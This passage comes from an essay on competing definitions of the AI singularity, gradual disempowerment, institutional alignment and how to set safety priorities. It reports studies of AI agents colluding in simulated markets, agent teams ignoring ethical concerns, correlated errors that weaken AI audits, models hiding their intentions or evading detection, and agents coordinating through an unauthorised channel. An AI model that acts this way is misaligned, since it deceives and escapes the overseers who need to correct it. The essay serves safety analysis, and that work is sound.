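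### What would count as evidence against drift

Not every new use of AI is a sign of disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the concept still needs a formal definition, and that researchers have to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. For example, an official who uses AI to read 500 public comments instead of 20 may be serving the public better.

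*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests that permanent disempowerment requires both that people have lost their influence and that they have no realistic way to regain it. Evidence that people can still take decisions back from AI without unbearable losses would therefore count against permanent disempowerment, even if they were delegating more every year. For example, American regulators revoked the licence of the self-driving car company Cruise, which then fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. That was fairly easy because few people depended on Cruise's cars. Withdrawing an AI system that runs a country's hospitals or tax office would be a much better test of whether people can take decisions back.

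The disempowerment argument can also be tested. If institutions serve people because they need them, then people whose work AI has taken over should lose political influence. Researchers could follow towns or occupations where AI has replaced workers and check whether governments still respond to what the residents or former workers want, particularly when AI companies want something else. If governments still do so after ten or twenty years, their need for people probably matters less than Kulveit and colleagues think.

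Rising incomes and satisfied users would be much weaker evidence against drift, because people could lose their influence and still be comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, including how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much of the most popular culture it produces. These measures track how much people have delegated, so it is also necessary to measure how often people overrule AI and whether the institution then does what they asked.

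## Alignment priorities under diffuse transformation

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next leap in intelligence to come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents. They point out that earlier leaps, such as language, writing and law, came from new ways of combining minds, not from better individual brains. They think there may never be a single machine that outgrows everyone else, which is what much of AI safety policy prepares for. In their view, policies based on this "monolithic singularity" address the wrong danger, and building institutions for agents deserves as much effort as building the agents.

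Someone who expects a diffuse transformation would track how much people delegate to AI and how often they overrule it, and would also test how AI systems behave in groups. People would probably have years or decades to react, but no single event would mark the point when it was too late. Power would go to the institutions that delegate most successfully, and perhaps to nobody a court or an electorate could hold responsible. The right to have a person reconsider a decision is the human check most likely to fail first, because officials who face thousands of AI decisions a day may simply approve them.

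### Debate inside a single model

Evans and colleagues rely partly on research into how AI models reason. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of the essay's three authors, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models questioned themselves and changed their approach far more often, even in texts of similar length. An AI judge also found several distinct "voices" in their reasoning, such as one that proposes ideas and another that finds fault with them.

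To test whether this helps, the researchers found a pattern of activity in a small model linked to exclamations such as "Oh!" in conversation. They strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and the model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. In another experiment, they rewarded a small model only for correct answers in the right format, and it began to question and contradict itself more.

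This is good evidence that arguing with itself helps a model reason, but much weaker evidence about what form powerful AI will take. All the voices come from one model, which one company can train, copy and control, so Good's ultraintelligent machine could also contain such a society. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion.

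### Many minds can still explode

A society of agents could also grow explosively. The growth equation for AI research already assumes many copies working at once, and good institutions for agents could reduce the duplicated work that λ accounts for. If β is 0.9 and better organisation raises λ from 0.8 to 1, *r* rises from 0.9 to 1.1, so each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last instead of slower.

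Some policies designed for a single machine would also work for many. For example, a waiting period before a company uses a new model in research applies equally to one copy and to a million.

A crowd of agents may also be less diverse than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for example whether one contradicts the other. If *k* judges make mistakes with an average correlation of φ, their votes carry as much information as

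k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391 on the main test, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On the same measure, human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8.

Those models are old, but newer ones may be even more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities rose. Copies of one model are probably the least diverse group. A commentary on Anthropic's tests of agent teams, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, reports that the agents generally did the same thing in the same situation.

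### Roles and rules instead of trust

Even if the plural view is wrong about intelligence explosions, companies and governments will run large numbers of interacting agents and need some way to control them. Evans and colleagues compare training on human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that this method can scale to billions of agents. Their alternative is institutional alignment, which controls AI systems through roles, rules and mutual checks as well as training. A court, for example, works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury may do, whoever fills those roles.

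An AI agent's role would specify what the agent can see and do, and who can overrule it. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) proposes giving agents that check work different information from the agents that produce it, and having the software enforce the difference. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, adds that reviewers should record their judgements before they see anyone else's. Because operators can copy or replace an agent at will, he would hold the operator responsible rather than the agent. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026) warns against duties that their holders can't perform, such as a duty to stop suspicious payments without access to the payment system.

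Experiments with simulated markets suggest that enforcement matters more than instructions in preventing collusion between AI agents. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two AI-run firms repeatedly decide how much to make of two products, whose prices fell as output rose. The firms often divided the market, each concentrating on one product, although nobody had told them to collude. They colluded severely in 50% of 90 runs without any rules. Banning collusion in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. When the researchers added a simple program that monitored the market and imposed warnings, suspensions and fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

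The program monitored market concentration and specialisation, which the researchers also used to score collusion. The agents may therefore have learned to keep both measures low without competing much harder. The researchers also knew what output would be under fair competition, which real regulators rarely know.

Institutional alignment could itself reduce human influence. If AI does the work, audits it and hears the appeals, the institution may run well and leave people nothing to decide. Evans and colleagues say that people will stay in these institutions, but don't explain why they would once AI can fill every role more cheaply. One of their examples is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their effect on the wider economy. They admire the system for being more intelligent than the scribe, but the scribe's position is much like the one that people who fear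 gradual disempowerment want to avoid.

### An AI audit of a hiring system

Evans and colleagues suggest that AI at a labour department could audit a company's hiring algorithm. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply and the company's AI wrongly rejects 100 of them. The department's AI reassesses every application and reports any disagreement, but it also wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. The number of mistakes it misses depends on how often both systems reject the same qualified people.

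Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If the systems have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong in a share of cases equal to

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

| Department's model | Correlation of errors | Wrongful rejections missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes independent errors | 0 | 10 |
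| From a different family | 0.26 | 33 |
| From the same family | 0.36 | 42 |
| Identical, with the same instructions and information | 1 | 100 |

The two middle correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured from models' internal judgements of true and false statements, so the figures for hiring could differ. The last row is the most dangerous because the audit finds nothing, which looks like a clean result.

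Using a model from a different family helps only a little. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of false statements that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and slightly raised it by another. Accuracy matters more. A department model from a different family that also had half the error rate would miss 22 wrongful rejections instead of 33. Even a different type of AI may not make independent errors, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and language models made mistakes in the same places.

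The department can find some shared errors without knowing who is qualified. It could ask both systems whether Ana is better suited than Ben, and separately whether Ben is better suited than Ana. If both systems answer yes both times, they share an error. But this test can't detect a consistent prejudice, because a system that always prefers Ben never contradicts itself.

For that, the department needs evidence that doesn't come from either model. It could count how many people from each group the company hires, which takes only a spreadsheet and doesn't depend on a tool that shares the model's blind spots. To find out whether rejected applicants were qualified, it could have the company interview a random sample of people whom both systems had rejected. *JuryProbe* (2026) does something similar in fact-checking, using outside evidence to check cases where agreement among AI judges is unreliable.

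An audit of one company can also miss a problem across the whole job market. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% received none. Some of them were surely unsuitable, but a good applicant whom all the models misjudge would also be rejected by every firm.

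### Why aligned assistants don't add up to an aligned society

Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs at 100 companies, and each person applies to ten. Each company receives about 100 applications, which a recruiter can read. AI assistants then make it easy for everyone to apply to all 100 companies, so each company receives 1,000 applications and buys AI to screen them. There are still only 100 jobs, but anyone who goes back to ten applications cuts their chance of getting one from about 10% to about 1%. Each AI system has served its user, but together they have produced a hiring process that nobody chose, in which people no longer read most applications.

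Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment does not "compose", meaning that aligned agents may form a harmful group, and a group that works well may still harm the society around it. He concludes that safety needs continuous monitoring and accountability as well as better models, because certifying a model once does not guarantee that everything built from it will be safe.

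The effect appears in teams of agents that share a goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on twelve tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. One task was to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. On the ten consulting tasks, human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave team proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for proposals from a single agent.

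Each team member worked on a narrow part of the task and tended to leave ethics out. When some agents raised concerns, others ignored them and stopped including them in emails. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work. With a newer model, Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on the consulting tasks fell from 0.48 to about 0.05, but a gap of 0.14 on a news recommendation task did not shrink. The OpenAI models in the study showed no consistent gap. Better training of individual models can therefore solve the problem in some cases, but a company has to test the whole team to find out whether it has.

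Agents can also push one another away from their own preferences. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, had groups of 50 copies of a model repeatedly choose between two opinions after learning what the others had chosen. An agent chose the opinion it favoured with a probability of

½ [1 + tanh(c(m + h))]

where *c* is the strength of conformity, *h* is the strength of the agent's own preference, and *m* runs from −1 if everyone else disagrees with it to 1 if everyone agrees. The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. With *c* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses its favoured opinion 60% of the time. If 95% of the group disagrees, it does so only 4% of the time, so the group stays stuck on an opinion that none of its members favours.

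In this experiment, "misaligned" means only that a group departs from the model's default opinion, which may be no better than the alternative. De Marzo and colleagues also warn that a few manipulative agents can permanently change a group's opinion, but in their main example it took 35 alongside 50 ordinary agents.

The evidence on cascading errors is mixed. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how agents reuse one another's output until a false statement becomes the group's settled view. But in 500 runs reported in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), errors shrank as work passed between different models. In chains of three agents, a score for false content fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. Peer review among agents can also help. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) cites a study in which structured review reduced ethical violations by 89%, but many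 of Shen and colleagues' reviewers let problems through.

Researchers therefore need to find out which arrangements make agents correct one another. Törnberg proposes putting identical populations of agents under different rules and comparing the results, an experiment that is nearly impossible with human societies. The proposal is sensible, though Törnberg has a stake in it because he runs an experimental journal for AI researchers based on such rules.

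### Research on people and their institutions

Under this definition, research on users becomes as important as research on models. Großmann points out that AI may change the values by which people later judge it. If someone's opinions shift during a year with an AI adviser, researchers can't tell from their satisfaction afterward whether the adviser served them well or changed what they wanted. Researchers could record people's beliefs and values first, give the adviser to a random half of them, and compare the two groups a year later. They could also withdraw the adviser for a month to see which decisions people still felt able to make.

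Human influence inside institutions is just as hard to measure. If an official overrules an AI system in only 1% of cases, the system may be excellent or the official may have stopped paying attention. An agency could tell the difference by secretly adding 100 wrong recommendations and blocking any that the official approves before they take effect. Catching 95 of them would be reassuring, but catching only ten would mean that the official provided little check on the system.

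Researchers also have to decide what alignment means for a group that disagrees. Suppose three equally large groups rank possible uses for a piece of city land:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Homes | Park | Factory |
| B | Park | Factory | Homes |
| C | Factory | Homes | Park |

If two thirds of people prefer homes to a park, two thirds a park to a factory, and two thirds a factory to homes, an AI system that tries to follow the majority has no stable answer. A city could hold two votes in a fixed order, but the order would then decide the winner. Großmann accepts that a fair process is a more realistic aim than a single correct set of values, but notes that people must then agree on what is fair. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests that AI could map what people want and help them find compromises. This would help where a compromise exists,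 but give some power to whoever designed the map.

### Levers for resilience

Liability gives companies a reason to keep human checks. In the earlier example, a $5 review broke even at an error rate of about 0.56%. If the company also had to pay for $9,000 of harm to other people, on top of its own $1,000 loss, the review would break even at about 0.056%. But liability works poorly when many systems cause the harm together. An applicant rejected by 20 companies may have no claim against any of them, because none of them owed the applicant a job.

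A law could also give people the right to have a human decide important cases. That person would need enough time and authority to change the result. An official who handles 400 appeals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably uphold nearly all of the original decisions.

Incident reporting would help reveal failures that no single company can see. If 200 companies each have one odd but minor failure a year from the same cause, only a shared database can show the connection. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into system-wide failures. Companies can't rely on testing to catch such failures before release, because current evaluations fail to measure how agents behave in groups, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. The July break-in at Hugging Face was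 partly a failure of this kind, since the agents coordinated through a channel OpenAI had not authorised.

Rules for particular sectors can be more specific than a general AI law. A competition authority can watch market concentration, while a hospital regulator can count missed diagnoses. Sector regulators also know which services need a manual backup, and could require a hospital to practise working without its AI for a day. But they can miss problems that cross sectors, as when a bank and an insurer use the same model and refuse the same customers.

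Competition between model providers makes it easier for a hospital or ministry to replace a system that fails, as long as the institution keeps its own data and staff who know how to switch. Competition does less to prevent shared mistakes, because models from different companies make many of the same ones. Common standards for how agents communicate would also make switching easier. *Positive Alignment* proposes that neutral bodies govern these standards, as the Linux Foundation already does for two of them.

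Most of these levers need someone outside the companies who can inspect AI systems. *Positive Alignment* proposes institutions similar to auditing firms that would keep testing systems after release. Companies would have some influence over auditors they paid, so governments also need their own experts, computing power and test data. Evans and colleagues want checks to run in both directions, such as having AI in the courts review AI in the executive branch. Checks on government would matter even more once it could inspect every company with few people able to inspect it.

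### If AI improves faster than institutions

The main objection to this programme is that it would come too late. If companies trained a new leading model every three months, a law that takes three years to pass would arrive twelve generations late, and more if the self-improvement loop got faster. Public agencies would also need years to recruit and train auditors.

More capable agents could also weaken the institutions. A companion paper to the market experiment, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), argues that agents can have any aims as long as detection and penalties make misconduct unprofitable. Suppose collusion earns an agent an extra $100. If the authorities detect half of all cases, a fine above $200 would deter it. If the agent learns to hide collusion so well that they detect only 5% of cases, the fine has to exceed $2,000. A fine of any size would fail to deter an agent that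 could take control of the authority imposing it.

Some of these measures, such as a right to a human decision and keeping hospitals able to run without AI, would still work after many generations of models. Incident reporting could start within months, and a speed limit on self-improvement would give the slower reforms more time. But none of this replaces checking a powerful model before it works on its successor. If that model has a hidden aim and the auditors use copies of it, the separation of powers would be only formal.

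## Setting priorities when several definitions are in play

A funder who can pay for only one team might have to choose between aligning successor systems, which matters most in an intelligence explosion, and reforming institutions, which matters most in a diffuse transformation. The funder can usually make this choice without deciding which definition of the singularity is correct, because most of the disagreement is about what will happen and how soon.

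### Definition or belief

In April 2025, Lifland and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay on AI as a normal technology the same month. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the disagreement between the two camps "paradigmatic", but explains it with a forecast that AI will enter a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years and end up far beyond the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

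Later that year, members of both camps wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together. They first defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within a decade. Much of their remaining disagreement was about dates. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

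People can check whether a definition of the singularity matters to their plans by restating them without the word "singularity" and seeing whether the plans change.

### A scoring example

Suppose a research or reform agenda is worth

S × (1 − L/W)

where *S* is the stakes (how much good the work would do if it paid off at once), *L* is the number of years before it pays off, and *W* is the number of years available. If *L* exceeds *W*, the work comes too late and is worth nothing. The part in brackets is the share of the available time in which people can use the results. For example, a safeguard that takes one year to build when there are four years available protects people for three quarters of that time.

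Suppose aligning successors takes one year and institutional reform takes eight. Reform is slow partly because of fixed schedules, which better advice can't shorten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. Its meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine was almost a month after the trial results came out.

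The stakes are 10 for the agenda that best suits each process and 5 for the other.

| Process | Years available | Aligning successors | Institutional reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | 2 | 10 × (1 − 1/2) = 5 | 0, because 8 years is too long |
| Diffuse transformation | 20 | 5 × (1 − 1/20) = 4.75 | 10 × (1 − 8/20) = 6 |
| Even odds of each | | About 4.9 | 3 |

A funder who is sure of an intelligence explosion should back work on successors, and one who is sure of a diffuse transformation should back reform. At even odds, work on successors is clearly the better choice, and it stays better as long as the chance of an explosion is above 20%.

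Two funders who enter the same probabilities, stakes and years in this calculation will back the same team, even if one uses "singularity" to mean runaway AI and the other uses it to mean social change. If one puts the chance of an explosion at 10% and the other at 60%, they will back different teams even when they share a definition.

A definition is misleading when it fixes *S* or *W* implicitly. For example, someone who says that all safety work must be finished before the singularity has probably assumed that *W* is short, and someone who defines the singularity as the most important event in history has assumed that *S* is high. Either assumption may be right, but the definition is not evidence for it.

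### How easily the ranking changes

The numbers are invented, and changing just one of them can reverse the ranking at even odds.

| Change | Aligning successors | Institutional reform |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| An explosion leaves one year instead of two | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| The chance of an explosion is 10% instead of 50% | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Reform takes one year instead of eight | 4.9 | 6.0 |

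If an explosion leaves only one year, work on successors also comes too late to help. A funder who starts to expect a faster explosion, one that leaves less than about 14 months, may therefore have a reason to move money away from the work meant for explosions. The more encouraging result for one-year reforms suggests that funders should look for quick institutional changes, such as incident reporting, before they give up on institutions.

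The higher-scoring agenda shouldn't necessarily get all the money, because the first researchers on a topic often achieve more per person than later ones. If results grow with the square root of spending, the best split in the original example is about 73% for aligning successors and 27% for reform.

Waiting for better evidence can be worse than acting immediately. Suppose the funder spends a year finding out which process is under way, delaying either agenda by a year. In an explosion, work on successors would then produce results only as time runs out, and would be worth nothing. In a diffuse transformation, reform would still be worth 5.5. The average is 2.75, well below the 4.9 from funding work on successors immediately.

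In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject basing policy on estimates of the probability of AI risks. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but they see no comparable basis for AI risk. They note that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. People also disagree about whether some policies reduce the danger or increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the main assumptions turned out to be wrong.

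Nobody should put much trust in a score of 4.9, but a funder who won't name a probability still has to choose what to fund. With these stakes and years, choosing institutional reform means betting that the chance of an explosion is below 20%. The calculation is more useful for finding such break-even points than for producing scores, because people can argue about whether the chance is above or below 20%.

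### Minds or tools

Many people choose a definition of the singularity based on what they already believe causes progress. Some think progress is limited mainly by how well individual minds can think. To them, "singularity" obviously means an intelligence explosion, because machines that think better would remove that limit. Others think progress comes from a growing stock of tools, factories, energy supplies and ways of cooperating, as well as from individual minds. They expect better machine minds to remove only one bottleneck among many, so they tend to think of the singularity as gradual change across society.

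If thinking takes up 90% of the time needed to develop a new technology, faster thinking can speed up development at most tenfold. If thinking takes up 30%, the limit is about 1.4-fold.

Some historical evidence supports the second view. Human brains have changed little in the past 20,000 years, while human abilities have grown enormously. Evans and colleagues mention the "cultural ratchet", psychologist Michael Tomasello's term for how knowledge builds up over generations without anyone having to rediscover all of it. Computers have also been far better than people at arithmetic for decades without causing explosive growth.

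But this evidence is weaker than it looks. Brains barely changed, so history can't show what would have happened if they had improved much more. Arithmetic is also only a small part of research, so a machine that can choose and run its own experiments could have a much larger effect than a calculator.

People's views about progress don't fully determine how they define the singularity. Hanson, for example, thinks growth could explode without any machine becoming more intelligent than a person. Still, asking people what they think limits progress will probably reveal more than asking for their definition.

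### When the wording changes policy

People who agree on every fact and probability can still end up with different policies if they define the singularity differently, because a law needs a trigger that officials can check. Suppose a country plans to open an emergency AI agency when the singularity begins. If the trigger is a doubling of the pace of AI research, METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times, so the agency may open soon. Economic growth is still far below the level needed if the trigger is 30% a year.

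Recursive self-improvement causes the same difficulty. Amodei complains that people often treat it as "a binary when in fact it is a broad spectrum of activities". AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data and to make the calculations on their chips more efficient. A ban on any AI contribution to successor systems would therefore stop routine work, while a ban on self-improvement with no human involvement would not yet stop anything. Amodei's proposed waiting period falls between these extremes, but regulators would have to decide which models are capable enough to be covered.

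The wording also influences whom governments consult. An official who thinks of the singularity as a single dangerous invention might turn to experts on nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the core techniques for building AI are widely known.

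Even a careful study has to choose a perspective. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* mainly treats AI as a powerful technology spreading through fallible institutions, or as a path to autonomous systems that people may be unable to control. It relies less on the view that AI is a "mirage", because the first two perspectives make global risks easier to see. This is reasonable for a study of global risk, but the risks it finds are not independent evidence for the perspectives it chose.

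Public expectations matter too. If a company announces that the singularity has arrived and most people's lives don't change, the public may take the company's next warning less seriously. If people believe the announcement, their reaction could change how AI develops, as in Jedlička's social singularity.

### The same confusion over "alignment"

"Alignment" has competing meanings as well. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three goals that researchers pursue under that name:

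- Task reliability means that an AI system does what its developers or users want.
- Social judiciousness means that the system does not create or worsen harmful trends in the society that uses it.
- Takeover avoidance means that a very capable system does not pursue harmful aims of its own, such as taking control from people.

Progress towards one goal can make another harder to reach. Making a chatbot more accurate reduces the misinformation it spreads, but may make a model with a hidden aim better at scheming. The social media feeds that Altman criticised are reliable but not good for society. Training a model to keep its written reasoning inoffensive may teach it to hide its intentions.

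These differences matter for the law. The European Union's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" but does not separate the three goals when it discusses audits. An auditor might therefore test a model for demographic bias when the main concern is whether it can copy itself, or the reverse. Experts may not correct the mistake, because they work in separate communities. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite others in their own field.

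Jha and colleagues argue that no single ideal can include all three goals, since some measures advance one and set back another. That conclusion goes too far. A medicine can help the heart and harm the liver, but doctors can still talk about a patient's overall health as long as they check both organs. Jha and colleagues also give examples of what might happen, but leave later research to measure how often reducing false statements makes a model better at scheming.

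Their explanation of the disagreement is more convincing. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give low priority to preventing one probably think it is unlikely. Agreeing on a definition of alignment would not change their minds.

### Levers that help in one case and harm in another

Governments can't always resolve these disagreements by compromise, because the same measure may reduce one danger and increase another.

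| Lever | Intelligence explosion | Incomprehensibility horizon | Explosive growth | Diffuse transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central AI project | Might help | Unclear | Probably harms | Probably harms |
| Open model weights | Probably harms | Mostly helps | Mostly helps | Mostly helps |
| Slowing development | Helps | Helps if experts use the time to catch up | Delays benefits | Helps only if institutions use the time |

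If Western countries built AGI through one project instead of several competing companies, that project could spend longer on each generation of models without a domestic rival overtaking it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds the overall effect on safety much less clear. Pooling Western chips might increase the American lead over China and allow more time for a pause, but China might pool its own chips in response. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to stop. One project could use the government's best security, but it would be a more attractive target for theft.

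The effect on power is easier to predict. With a single project, fewer qualified outsiders could expose a secret loyalty in its models, and its customers would have no other supplier. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly for this reason. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, but it could later withdraw permission. Competing developers are more likely to keep selling access because they need the income to survive.

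Open weights let anyone download and run a model. They can lower prices, let independent researchers examine a model, and give a hospital or ministry a system that no supplier can take away. But nobody can recall them once they are published, so if a model turns out to have a hidden aim or can greatly speed up AI research, regulators can't reliably make everyone with a copy observe a waiting period.

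Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on open weights would gain only a few months, and that governments would need ever stricter controls to gain more time. They prefer to strengthen society's defences. When worms spread across the early internet, people responded with better software updates, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws, rather than restricting access to computers. This is a good argument about people who misuse AI, but it is less convincing for a model that corrupts its successor inside an AI company, because better security in schools and hospitals would not prevent that.

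A few extra months also add more value when little time is left. In the scoring example, three extra months would raise the value of aligning successors in an explosion from 5 to about 5.6, but would raise the value of institutional reform in a diffuse transformation only from 6 to 6.05.

Proposals to slow AI development differ greatly in how long a delay they involve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for slower progress in AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. Anthropic's later 14-day waiting period disappointed Häggström (2026), who compares it, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. At the other extreme, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence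 until 2040.

A long delay would change the scoring example much more than a short one. If people had 14 years instead of two before an intelligence explosion became uncontrollable, the score for aligning successors would rise from 5 to 9.3 and the score for institutional reform from 0 to 2.1. A delay of a few weeks would leave reform at 0. People who care mainly about institutions therefore have a reason to support a long delay, even if they are indifferent to a short one.

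Delaying new models would do less to address a diffuse transformation, because companies could keep handing decisions to the models they already have. A long delay would also need strong enforcement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a government measure more "extraordinary", and so harder to justify, if it acts on harm that has not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process.

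A long delay clearly acts on harm that has not yet happened, but whether it restricts the wrong people depends on the threat. A developer is not directly responsible when criminals misuse its model, but it is when a runaway loop occurs inside its own data centre. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can therefore accept Narayanan and Kapoor's principle and still support strict limits on AI companies. Those limits would not have to bypass democracy, since a legislature could pass them.

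### Measures that might help under all four definitions

Narayanan and Kapoor call some policies "no regret" because they would help whatever happens with AI. Their examples include protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, setting up early warning systems and requiring companies to report harmful incidents. In a joint essay, they and the *AI 2027* team also support independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside safety researchers. Both groups want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

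Agreement between the two camps is encouraging, but they don't represent all four definitions. One camp expects an intelligence explosion, and the other expects slow economic change with people still in charge. Both agree, for example, that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but someone who fears gradual disempowerment would object that this spread could cause people to lose their influence.

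Both camps can also be wrong about the same thing. In Asterisk, both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029. The mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest that this was much too cautious.

To work under all four definitions, a measure should start to help soon, reduce part of each threat and do little harm. Five candidates come fairly close to meeting these criteria, but each has a weakness.

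| Measure | Likely time before it helps | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Months | Intelligence explosion: the first serious incident may be too severe to learn from |
| Whistleblower protection | Months | Diffuse transformation: the harmful decisions may be legal and already public |
| Access for outside evaluators | Months | Incomprehensibility horizon: evaluators may not understand what they see |
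| Technical experts in government | Years | Intelligence explosion: the government may hire them too late |
| Essential services that can run without AI | Months to years | Explosive growth: companies that skip the expense can charge less |

Companies can sometimes act quickly. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and the company had begun working with them by the end of November. He writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

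Legislation has been slower. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026 that the federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety research, although both camps wanted all three. President Trump's order the following month only requested evaluations before release. Broad agreement on a policy therefore doesn't mean it will take effect in time.

The table omits audits because the word "audit" could mean almost anything. To be useful under all four definitions, an audit would have to examine how the model influences its successors, whether people can still check its work, whether it is secretly loyal to a small group, and how often people overrule it. A law that requires "alignment audits" without specifying what they must examine could leave out most of these questions.

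Of the five measures, incident reporting and outside access come closest to helping in every case. But both mainly produce information, which prevents harm only if somebody can act on it. METR, for example, could conclude that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, but it had no authority to stop the next training run.

Even if governments adopted these measures now, they would still have to choose between policies that conflict. Some are easier to reverse than others. A government can end a waiting period after a year if it proves unnecessary, but it can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If it wants to allow open weights for now and restrict them once AI can do most AI research, it has to set the threshold low enough to act before a company publishes the weights of the first model that can.
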